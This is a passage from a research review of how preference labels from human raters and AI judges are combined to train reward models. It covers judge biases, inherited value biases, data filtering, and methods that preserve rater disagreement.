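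| Tied | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Contested | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly contested | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge named a winner as often when raters disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner less often for contested pairs, but not for strongly contested ones.

The judge also consistently favored certain kinds of answers. When one answer complied with a contested request and the other refused, it chose the complying answer in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. When both answers refused, it tended to choose one that encouraged the user to seek professional help (77% wins, 12% losses) and to reject one that flatly said it could not comply (22% wins, 71% losses). For ambiguous prompts, its scores averaged 8.5 out of 10 for answers that covered several interpretations and 6.9 for answers that asked what the user meant.

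Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 prompts they estimated to be most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests. In 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying answer every time. A chatbot that refused whenever some users would object to compliance would have lost all 21 comparisons, so a chatbot can lose points for following a defensible policy. These figures don't show how far the judge departed from the human raters, most of whom may also have preferred compliance.

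Some evidence suggests that language models can recognize contested questions. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models answered questions about court opinions and could choose "Unknown/Hard to Say". The models were less certain on questions where the three human annotators agreed less. The option to call a question hard may encourage more caution than the option to call a tie. The difficulty of a legal question may also be more obvious than the difficulty of choosing between two chatbot answers.

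Some research has suggested that AI judges outperform people on the items people dispute most. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this result can appear even when the judge is no better than the people. Researchers often compare the judge with the median of the human ratings but compare the humans with one another, and a median is easier to match than a single person's rating. They also select contested items by disagreement among those same humans, which lowers the humans' measured agreement but not the judge's. In the paper's own test, a human rater put in the judge's place also seemed to outperform the others on contested summaries of computer code.

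After correcting for the first problem, they found that the best judges from three earlier studies agreed with people less than a human rater did overall. The newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better. The ratings concerned software, so they are weak evidence about taste in chatbot answers, but there is no sign in them that newer models have solved the problem. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) warns that training a model to reason on problems with one checkable answer may even make it worse at predicting human disagreement.

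### How a judge's preferences enter training data

If a developer uses an AI judge's labels to train another model, the judge's preferences become part of the training data. Collecting more labels does not remove them. In the analysis by Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, the expected squared error of a training step that uses only AI labels is:

error = B² + σ² / N

Each set of labels pushes the model in some direction. B is the systematic difference between the direction the AI's labels push it and the direction human labels push it, σ² is the random variation from one AI label to the next, and N is the number of AI labels. As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but B² stays the same.

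Suppose raters are evenly divided over whether a chatbot should comply with certain requests, while a judge favors compliance by 68 to 18, as on MultiPref. A reward model trained on the human labels would give complying answers no lead, but one that learned the judge's average preference would give them a lead of about 1.3 points (ln(68/18)). A million more labels from the judge would make that estimate more precise without removing the lead. With the weak training penalty of β = 0.1, optimization would turn the lead into odds of about 590,000 to 1 in favor of complying.

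Frankel and colleagues estimate the judge's bias by having it label some pairs that people have also labeled, then correct for part or all of the difference. The correction is only as good as the human labels. If those are majority votes, it moves the model towards the majority's preference and doesn't account for the dissenters' preferences.

### Whose opinions reward models favor

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the scores of seven open reward models with Americans' answers to 493 Pew survey questions. For each question, she had the models score every answer option, converted the scores into percentages, and measured how closely those percentages matched the answers of 60 demographic groups.

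The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but the order of groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They came closest to people from the South with less formal education. Instructions to answer as a member of a particular group had little effect.

The ranking may partly reflect the method. Suppose one group splits 50/50 on a question with two options and another splits 80/20. A reward model that scores the second group's favorite only 0.1 points higher produces percentages of 52.5 and 47.5. By Elle's measure, the model is much closer to the first group, although it prefers the option that most of the second group chose. Groups with more internal disagreement could therefore look well represented by any model with small score gaps.

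*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) later tested 27 reward models and found a less consistent pattern. Leading models tended to prefer sentences that contradicted stereotypes about race and religion, but sentences that matched stereotypes about gender and profession. These tendencies canceled out in the overall score, so the models looked neutral. The direction of the bias also varied from model to model.

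### Bias from aggregation and bias from the base model

Neither study can show where a bias came from, because the reward models differed in base model, preference data and training method. Tracing a bias to majority voting requires changing how the labels are combined while keeping everything else the same. Zhang and colleagues did this, and the clearest effect was on confidence, which averaged 0.76 with majority labels and 0.65 with all labels across all the MultiPref test pairs. Their results don't show whether the vote also changed whose preferences the model favored.

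*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) offers more direct evidence about groups. It fits a separate model to each demographic group's safety labels and another to the majority labels, then compares the rules the models learned. Most groups had rules that identified items as unsafe when the majority had called them safe, and a model trained on the majority labels would not learn those rules. But the rules can only make an item look less safe, so the comparison misses groups more lenient than the majority.

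The majority group keeps its numerical advantage even when labels aren't combined by majority vote. *PAFO* (2026), which proposes a way of training reward models for different groups, notes that a model trained on everyone's data tends to learn the majority group's preferences because that group supplies most of the labels.

Some of a reward model's biases come from the language model it is built on, not from the preference labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom". The researchers then tested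 ten leading reward models on 27 positively worded prompts of this kind. Those based on Llama gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, and those based on Gemma to words about relationships. The pattern reversed on 27 negatively worded prompts, such as those asking for the worst thing ever. The original language models showed the same difference.

They then trained their own reward models from small versions of Gemma and Llama, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the difference between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. With around 100,000 pairs from another dataset, it mostly disappeared, so enough preference data can override at least some of what a reward model inherits from its base model. But reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another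 team's Gemma and Llama reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000, perhaps because their training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities.

These tests mostly used one-word answers, so they don't show how often the base model would change a choice between two full responses. But they do mean a developer can't assume a reward model's viewpoint came from its raters. If two reward models trained on the same labels favor different values, changing how those labels are combined may not remove the difference.

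### Removing labels that look wrong

The best evidence for filtering comes from *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025). Its benchmark, PrefCleanBench, compares 13 ways of cleaning preference data. Some use an AI judge or reward models to find suspect labels, while others use rules of thumb, such as keeping the most complex prompts. Yeh and Li applied each method to four datasets, trained Llama-3-8B on the results with DPO, and compared each resulting model with one trained on the original data.

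The most successful method used a committee of six public reward models and flagged a pair if more than half of them scored the rejected answer above the chosen one. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave to the trained models' answers.

| Dataset | Original data | Flagged pairs removed | Flagged labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
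| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

If the flagged labels were mistakes, reversing them should have worked at least as well as removing them, because it would have corrected them. On Anthropic's data, reversing worked almost as well as removing, so many of the flagged labels there were probably mistakes. On PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2, reversing the labels worked much worse than leaving the data unchanged.

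Yeh and Li read 50 of the flagged HelpSteer2 pairs and found that many had poor prompts, such as a greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Some of the flagged labels were correct. Removing such pairs may well be sensible, but it mostly addresses ambiguous prompts rather than careless raters.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. Removing the flagged pairs was the best of the 13 methods on all four datasets when a reward model scored the results, but only on HelpSteer2 when GPT-4o compared answers to 200 test prompts. This method keeps the labels that reward models agree with, which gives it an advantage when another reward model does the scoring. GPT-4o judged the resulting models at least as good as the originals in 65–77% of comparisons, but this counts ties as successes, so a model only as good as the original would also score above 50%.

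One result also suggests that training runs varied a lot. When Yeh and Li removed only the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs that all six reward models had flagged, the average score fell to 3.27, but when they removed a larger set that included those pairs, it rose to 8.48. Label quality seems unlikely to explain both results.

Still, the committee method usually helped across eight training algorithms and five base models. The main exception was HelpSteer2, where the reward score fell for three of the five base models. NVIDIA had already removed the most contested pairs from that dataset, so there may have been less to gain from cleaning it again.

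### Training on pairs with large score gaps

Lin, Lu and colleagues tested a more direct form of filtering in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (2025). They trained a reward model on Anthropic's data, calculated the gap between its scores for the two responses in each training pair, and then trained a new reward model on only the pairs with the largest gaps.

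GPT-4 then compared the resulting language models' answers with the answers raters preferred in the test data. For Llama-2-7B, the win rate rose from 80% with all the data to 90% with the top 60% of pairs. For Mistral-7B, it rose from 64% to 75% with the top half. Random subsets did not produce gains this large. These are the best results from several cutoffs, so they probably overstate the benefit somewhat, but filtering helped at nearly every cutoff.

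Lin and colleagues' justification for removing labels holds even if those labels aren't wrong. If 60% of raters would choose answer A, a single label records the preference as if it were unanimous. That is more accurate when nearly everyone would choose the same answer. The alternative is to collect many more labels. They calculate that measuring an even split to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes 97 labels per pair.

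They also asked GPT-4 to judge 512 pairs 12 times each and found that its answers were more consistent when the reward model's gap was large. This need not conflict with the finding that gaps can't identify contested pairs, because asking one judge repeatedly is like retesting one rater. A judge that consistently preferred long answers would choose the long necklace answer every time, however divided people were about it. A filter based on score gaps may therefore remove close calls while leaving many strongly contested pairs in the data.

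The filtered reward models were about as accurate as the original on held-out pairs, but they gave the recorded winner a higher average probability. Lin and colleagues count this as an improvement. It probably is on agreed pairs, but on contested pairs it could mean that the model has become more confident without better grounds. They suspect that performance fell with the strictest filters because keeping too little data teaches the reward model "a relatively simplified preference".

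### Whether the test sets could reveal a loss

HelpSteer2 is the only dataset in these two cleaning studies that had clearly lost its most contested pairs beforehand. Both studies also used Anthropic's data, for which *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) reports a 37% rate of disagreement between raters. Lin and colleagues drew their test pairs at random from this data, so the test set should still include contested pairs. But each pair has only one label, so nobody can identify the contested pairs to check them separately.

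Scoring is a larger problem than missing test items. Both studies relied mainly on AI judges or reward models to score the trained models' answers. The only human check, by Yeh and Li, covered 50 items. If cleaning the data made a model better for most people and worse for a minority, a judge whose scores match the majority's preferences would show only an improvement.

Benchmarks for reward models also miss rater disagreement. RewardBench, from which Yeh and Li chose their committee, left out pairs whose labels its creators considered incorrect. Elle notes that reward models have reached about 95% accuracy on it. On MultiPref's individual labels, the two public models tested by Zhang and colleagues reached only 65% and 64%. Much of that difference is unavoidable, since no model can match every rater when the raters disagree, but the RewardBench score doesn't reflect this limit.

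Averaging can hide disagreement even in human labels. Each MultiPref pair has two labels from crowd workers and two from experts. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that the two groups' majority labels differed on many pairs but produced the same ranking of the dataset's six chatbots. With ten chatbots, the same amount of disagreement would change the ranking 86% of the time.

A better way to test cleaning would be to collect several human labels per test pair and report the reward model's accuracy separately for raters who usually agree with the majority and those who usually don't. If cleaning had mostly removed errors, the model should predict both groups' choices better. If it had removed a viewpoint, predictions would improve for the majority and get worse for the dissenters.

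## Trials of other aggregation and audit methods on preference data

A standard reward model gives each response a single score, which can't distinguish raters who are indifferent from raters who are evenly split between firm opinions. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the two with distributional reward models, which predict a spread of scores across raters. Other researchers have tried different ways to combine labels, choose whose labels count, or check the raters.

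### Predicting a spread of scores

In the mean-and-variance model, each answer's scores follow a bell curve with its own average and standard deviation. The difference between two answers' scores then also follows a bell curve. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the answers' curves until the area under the difference curve for each label matches the share of raters who gave that label.

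Suppose the average difference is zero for two pairs of answers, but its standard deviation is 0.5 for one pair and 3 for the other. The model then predicts these labels:

| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference, either way | Significant preference, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 31% | under 1% |
| 3 | 13% | 25% | 62% |

A Bradley–Terry model would give each response in both pairs a 50% chance of being preferred. The graded labels distinguish the pairs here, because raters who could only name a winner would split evenly on both.

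On HelpSteer2, where raters scored each answer separately, the five-class model predicts what share of raters will give each of the five possible scores. Zhang and colleagues measure how divisive an answer is by multiplying the predicted shares of the lowest and highest scores.

The table compares these models with a standard one. Accuracy is how often the model gave the higher score to the answer a rater preferred. Detection is the AUROC for finding strongly contested pairs, and guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

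| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Mean and variance, earlier version | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, new version | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Five classes | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The earlier version, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, learned only from which answer won, not from ties or strength of preference. It detected some contested pairs but lost much of its accuracy. The new version kept its accuracy, so a developer loses little by switching to it.

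The gain in detection is real but modest. With so few strongly contested pairs in each test set, a score of 0.58 is barely distinguishable from chance. Even a predictor that scores 0.65 is a weak filter. Suppose 150 of 1,000 pairs are strongly contested and the developer flags the 150 with the highest predicted disagreement. If the predictions for strongly contested pairs and for the rest follow bell curves of equal width, about 41 of the flagged pairs will be strongly contested, compared with about 23 under random flagging.

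A developer could drop the flagged pairs or pay for extra labels only for those. Zhang and colleagues point out that predicting disagreement is cheaper than collecting several labels for every pair. They also used the five-class model to find divisive prompts in the WildBench benchmark, averaging its predictions over answers from five leading chatbots. They suggest that benchmark designers remove such prompts. They did not train a language model on the predicted spread, leaving that to future work.

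Another option is to subtract part of the spread from an answer's score, so that the language model avoids divisive answers. This could hurt the people it is meant to help. In the college admissions example, mentioning the Pell Grant has a wide spread because it slightly annoys most students and greatly helps a few. Penalizing that spread would lead the model to leave the grant out.

### Training on soft labels

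Pan, Yu and colleagues, in *FGD-Align*, put the disagreement directly into the training of the language model. They turn the raters' labels for each pair into a number m between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no overall preference, and train with a modified form of DPO. The penalty for each pair is:

−[m × log σ(d) + (1 − m) × log σ(−d)]

Here d is the lead that the language model's own probabilities imply for answer A over answer B. Ordinary DPO on majority labels sets m to 1 or 0, which puts no limit on the lead. With m = 0.7, the penalty is lowest when the implied chance of preferring A is 70%.

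For each dataset, the method was tested on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 200 pairs on which raters clearly agreed and 200 on which they clearly disagreed. On MultiPref, accuracy on the agreed pairs rose from 80% with ordinary DPO to 90%, and detection of the contested pairs rose from 0.75 to 0.81. On HelpSteer2, accuracy rose from 93% to 97% and detection from 0.81 to 0.86.

These detection scores look much better than those of Zhang and colleagues, but the test was easier because it left out the pairs in between. The Qwen model already scored 0.73 and 0.79 before further training. When Pan and colleagues softened every MultiPref label by the same amount, the detection score was only about 0.55. The gain therefore seems to depend on softening contested labels more than agreed ones.

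The method also made the language model's answers more varied. On contested prompts, 44% of the two-word sequences in its answers were distinct, compared with 23% after ordinary DPO and 29% for the original Qwen model. More variety gives dissenters a better chance of seeing an answer they like, but no one surveyed dissenters to check whether they did.

Pan and colleagues say the method preserves minority preferences. This is true when raters split evenly but less true when one rater dissents alone, because the formula for m gives less weight to raters far from the consensus. This makes the method a softer form of consensus-based auditing, applied one pair at a time. If three raters say that A is clearly better and one says that B is, then under a standard reading of the formula, the dissenter's share of the total weight falls from 25% to about 7%, and m rises from 0.70 to 0.84.

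### Keeping disagreement during fine-tuning

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared five ways of handling disagreement by their effect on the finished language model. They recruited 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany, who each rated five chatbot answers to prompts about gender. Participants used a five-point scale to rate each answer for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities, which gave 27,375 ratings. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, which was sometimes given an added instruction, such as to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy. About three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

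The researchers then used the toxicity ratings to fine-tune seven language models with DPO. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 1.

| Treatment of the ratings | Average fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | 0.039 |

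Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority vote did. Some of this difference may come from the amount of data, since there were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 items, of which roughly 250 could have been unanimous. Ali and colleagues don't describe a comparison with equal amounts of data, so the poor result for unanimous items is weak evidence that filtering by consensus is itself harmful.

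Averaging may have done so much better than majority vote because of the five-point scale. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, since both methods produce one rating per item. If three raters choose 1, 2 and 5, there is no majority, and the researchers' procedure picks one of the ratings at random, while the average uses all three. The random picks would also explain why majority vote did hardly better than a single rater. The result is a good reason not to use majority vote on a fine scale, but it may not apply to choices between two answers, where three raters who each name a winner always produce a majority.

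Lower toxicity doesn't show that the models represented dissenters better. Dissenters can be stricter or more lenient than the majority, and a model that took lenient dissenters into account might produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores as more toxic. In the same study, men tended to rate the same answers as less toxic than women did, and models trained on men's ratings scored 0.035 higher for toxicity than models trained on women's. If men had been the dissenters, representing them better would have raised the toxicity score.

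The researchers could have measured representation by asking participants to rate the trained models' answers and reporting the results separately for participants who often disagreed with the majority. The only human check on the scores came from two experts, who assessed 50 answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini about 85% of the time.

### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues introduced jury learning in 2022 for classifying toxic comments. The method has developers choose explicitly whose opinions count. A model learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would label any comment. The developer then specifies a jury, for example twelve people of whom six are women and four are Black. The system draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts their labels and combines them into a verdict. In a field evaluation, the juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of classifications.

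That figure shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new verdicts were better. A jury balanced by demographics also may not be balanced in outlook, since Sap and colleagues found that beliefs predicted racism ratings much better than race or gender did. And if the jury decides by majority, three dissenters out of twelve still have no effect on the verdict.

### Protecting the worst-served group

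*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty et al., 2024) sorts raters into groups by their preferences and trains a reward model for each group. It then trains the language model to raise the reward of whichever group is worst off, rather than the average reward.

In the example, three types of user want summaries of different lengths. The medium summary has the lowest average value, but the new rule picks it because it is the only one that has value for all three types.

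Shirali and colleagues' objection to such rules applies here, because preference data don't determine the zero point of each type's scale. If all of Type 3's values were ten points higher, Type 3 would no longer affect the result, and the rule would choose at random between the long summary, which Type 1 values at 4, and the short one, which Type 2 values at 4. A developer has to set the zero points some other way, and that choice can decide the outcome.

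Another version avoids comparing rewards between groups. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) describes Group Robust Preference Optimization, also from 2024, as minimizing the training loss of the group whose labels the model predicts worst. In its simplest form, this rule is very vulnerable to careless raters. Suppose one group clicks at random. No model can reduce that group's average loss below ln 2, or about 0.69, and the only way to reach that level is to give both answers in every pair the same score. The rule would therefore stop the model from learning anything from the other groups. Protecting the worst-served group requires some way to distinguish a group with unusual opinions from one that clicks at random.

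Chakraborty and colleagues reported clear gains for minority groups without a loss for the majority. But Zhang and colleagues note that this study, like other early work on reward models for diverse users, simulated disagreement from features and frequencies the researchers chose. Groups in such data are internally consistent and easy to find. Real raters agree less within groups. Ali and colleagues found that Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 within groups defined by gender, politics or ethnicity.

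### Personalized rewards

Personalized reward models don't need to settle on one answer for everyone. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) gives each user a score built from a few shared components:

r_u(x, y) = λ_u1 × φ_1(x, y) + λ_u2 × φ_2(x, y) + …

The φ terms are the same for all users, and the λ terms are each user's own weights. If one component measures detail, a rater who likes the short necklace answer has a negative weight on that component. The method factors a table of users and answer pairs into user weights and pair scores, then trains a model to predict the pair scores from the text. In its human evaluation, each participant judged 30 pairs of answers. An algorithm chose the first 15, and the other 15 were chosen at random.

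*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) similarly infers each user's preferences from a reference set of that user's comparisons. A developer therefore needs data from the chatbot's users as well as from paid raters.

When a user has given few labels, a common statistical remedy is to blend the estimate for that person with the average for everyone. *PEBS* (2026) applies this idea to differences in how raters use a scale. The standard weight on the person's own data is:

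ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

τ² is how much people really differ, and V is the uncertainty in the estimate for this person. Suppose τ² is 1 and a single rating has a variance of 9. After three ratings, V is 3 and the person's own data get 25% of the weight. After 27 ratings, V is one third and they get 75%. A new user with unusual tastes at first gets much the same answers as everyone else.

Gârbacea argues that personalization helps people with minority preferences without making answers worse for the majority. She cites gains of 15–30% over general models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized writing and classification tasks. LaMP doesn't test whether a model correctly interprets a dissenting choice between two answers. The best reward models reached only 75.9% on a 2026 benchmark that does measure individual users' preferences, according to *PEBS*. Oh and colleagues say that the tests of two well-known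 personalization methods relied largely on simulated users or preferences between images.

Personalization also makes errors last longer. If a user picks the wrong algorithm because they missed a mistake, the system could learn that this user likes such answers. Gârbacea recognizes related risks, such as filter bubbles and manipulation, and proposes shared safety limits that no user's preferences can override, but those limits would not catch an ordinary factual mistake.

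### Giving strong dissent less weight

Oh and colleagues also want reward models that reflect minority preferences, but they give a minority label less weight the more it conflicts with a reward model trained on general preference data. They used PRISM ratings from seven countries, including Chile, Israel and Canada, and left out the United States and the United Kingdom as representing the majority. They first discard pairs on which the general model already agrees with the participant. Each remaining pair then gets this weight:

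W = min(exp((r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / β), 1)

The scores come from the general reward model. With β = 1, a label keeps half its weight if the general model's odds against it are two to one, and one ninth if they are nine to one.

The table gives the average accuracy of reward models based on a small general model from OpenAssistant. The column for agreeing pairs is an estimate from the other two columns, using the general model's own accuracy of 59%.

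| Training method | All test pairs | Pairs where the participant disagreed with the general model | Pairs where they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of a country's labels, equal weight | 62.1% | 27.4% | about 87% |
| Discarding only | 46.9% | 63.0% | about 36% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% | about 92% |
| Both, with tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% | about 88% |

Weighting alone made the country models better at predicting the preferences that the general model already predicted and worse at predicting the rest. Oh and colleagues don't regard the lower score on dissenting pairs as a failure, because a very high score could mean that a model has adopted extreme opinions. The full method beat ordinary training by 1.3 percentage points both on all pairs and on dissenting pairs. That advantage is probably overstated, because the tuned settings match those that scored best in trials on the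 same kind of test pairs. With a larger reward model, weighting alone scored 63.0% and ordinary training scored 62.9%.

Their main justification is that some minority labels are mistakes, and that a label is more likely to be one if it contradicts a strong consensus. Whether this is right depends on how often careful members of the minority share the consensus. Suppose a tenth of labels are random clicks, and consider two pairs on which the general model gives odds of nine to one:

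| Pair | Careful minority raters who reject the consensus | Dissenting labels that are random clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong algorithm against right one | 2% | 74% |
| College advice with the Pell Grant against advice without it | 95% | 6% |

The formula gives a dissenting label one ninth of its normal weight in both cases, even though strong conflict is good evidence of error for the algorithm and almost none for the grant. A large score gap is also poor evidence of consensus, since standard reward models had gaps just as large on contested MultiPref pairs as on agreed ones.

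In the examples that Oh and colleagues publish, some of the labels that lost weight look like mistakes and others look like real preferences. The most extreme cases include an answer about cheesecake that ends in stray computer code, which few people would choose on purpose. But the method also cut the weight of a Canadian participant's label to a quarter because that person gave 92 to an answer that declined to judge Nietzsche and 52 to one that discussed his ideas, which seems to reflect a taste for neutrality. The researchers say that reducing the influence of such labels keeps a model from becoming too cautious, but that is a view about how chatbots should behave, not evidence that the rater made a mistake. A Chilean participant's label kept half its weight even though the two scores were 94 and 93, a gap small enough to be an accident.

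The researchers acknowledge that they can't always separate inconsistent ratings from cultural differences. They could test whether strong conflict indicates error by showing participants the same pairs again. If it does, participants should change strongly conflicting labels more often than mildly conflicting ones.

### Bridging without a trial

No one seems to have published a trial of bridging on preference data with rater identities, although a small one would be easy to miss. Reward factorization and the Community Notes model already use the necessary mathematics, since both split a table of ratings by rater and item into shared and individual parts. A personalized reward model uses both parts, whereas bridging would train one language model on only the part of an answer's score that raters on every side share.

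A trial of bridging would need raters whose items overlap, or the model can't learn who usually disagrees with whom. Few of HelpSteer2's original raters had scored the same sets of items, and PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts. Bridging also can't settle a forced choice if one camp always wants the long necklace answer and the other always wants the short one, because the shared part of the difference is zero. It can then help only if the data include a third answer that both camps like, such as a short recommendation followed by optional detail.

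### Auditing raters without using consensus

A careful rater who disagrees with the others should still pass a test made only of questions with demonstrable answers. If careful raters get 98% of such questions right and careless ones get 80% right, a pass mark of 18 out of 20 would pass about 99% of careful raters, but also 21% of careless ones. With 40 questions and a pass mark of 36, only 8% of careless raters would pass.

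The developer has to choose these questions strictly, because if three of the 20 are matters of taste on which the answer key follows the majority, about 96% of careful dissenters fail. Staff who write test questions from their own preferences could easily include three such questions.

Bazaid and Zubiaga checked their Arabic-speaking raters with both clear-cut and repeated items, and found no one to remove. Ali and colleagues used other signs of inattention, excluding people who failed two questions that told them which option to select, finished in under five minutes, or gave the same rating on every scale. This removed about a quarter of recruits without comparing anyone's opinions with the majority's. However, Ali and colleagues didn't train models with and without the excluded ratings, so the benefit for training is unknown. It is also unknown for the repeat tests that Ghafouri and colleagues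 propose.

Attention checks and repeated items flag different raters. A rater who always picks the longer answer without reading it will be consistent on repeated items but fail attention checks in which the longer answer is wrong. A rater who reads carefully but has no opinion about the subject, such as necklaces, will pass the attention checks but may answer repeated items inconsistently.

Xu and colleagues propose recruiting raters as a survey does before the audit, by defining the target population and setting quotas for its groups, and reweighting the labels after the audit to correct remaining imbalances. If a group makes up 20% of users but 5% of raters, each of its labels would count four times. Reweighting would also multiply any careless clicks within the group, so the audit matters more when the group is small. Xu and colleagues report no trial of these recruitment methods.

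They also ask developers to publish every rater's labels, as has already happened with MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues and Pan and colleagues could not have run their experiments without those labels. The labels alone are enough to train a distributional reward model, but checking whether the same people dissent together also requires an ID that links each rater's labels. The ID need not reveal the rater's name.

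### Data, cost and outcomes

| Method | Data needed | Main extra cost | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional reward models | Several graded labels per item | More labels for the training set | Accuracy for individual raters, detection of contested pairs |
| Soft labels | Several graded labels per item | More labels | Accuracy on agreed pairs, confidence on contested ones |
| Keeping or averaging all ratings | Several ratings per item | More labels | Toxicity, as GPT-4o-mini scored it |
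| Jury learning | Many labels per rater, rater backgrounds | A model that predicts each rater | Share of classifications that changed |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Labels that reveal groups | One reward model per group | Results for simulated groups |
| Personalized rewards | Comparisons from each user | Collecting and storing user preferences | Accuracy for individual users |
| Less weight for strong dissent | Labels by country, a general reward model | Scoring each pair once | Accuracy on all pairs and on dissenting pairs |
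| Bridging | Overlapping labels, rater identities | More overlap between raters | None on preference data |
| Reference questions and repeats | 20–40 questions and 15–20 repeats per rater | A few percent more labels for raters with long assignments | Raters' accuracy and consistency |

Labels are most of the expense. At the price in Ghafouri and colleagues' example, one label for each of 10,000 pairs costs $5,250, including repeat tests, while four labels per pair cost $20,000. A developer with a fixed budget could collect four labels for a few thousand pairs, train a distributional reward model on them, and use it to choose which of the remaining pairs should get more than one label. At the current level of detection, this would choose pairs only slightly better than chance.

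The outcomes in the last column can't be ranked against one another, because a method can do well on one and badly on another. The models that Oh and colleagues trained by weighting alone were nearly as accurate overall as those from ordinary training, but their accuracy on dissenting pairs fell by a third.
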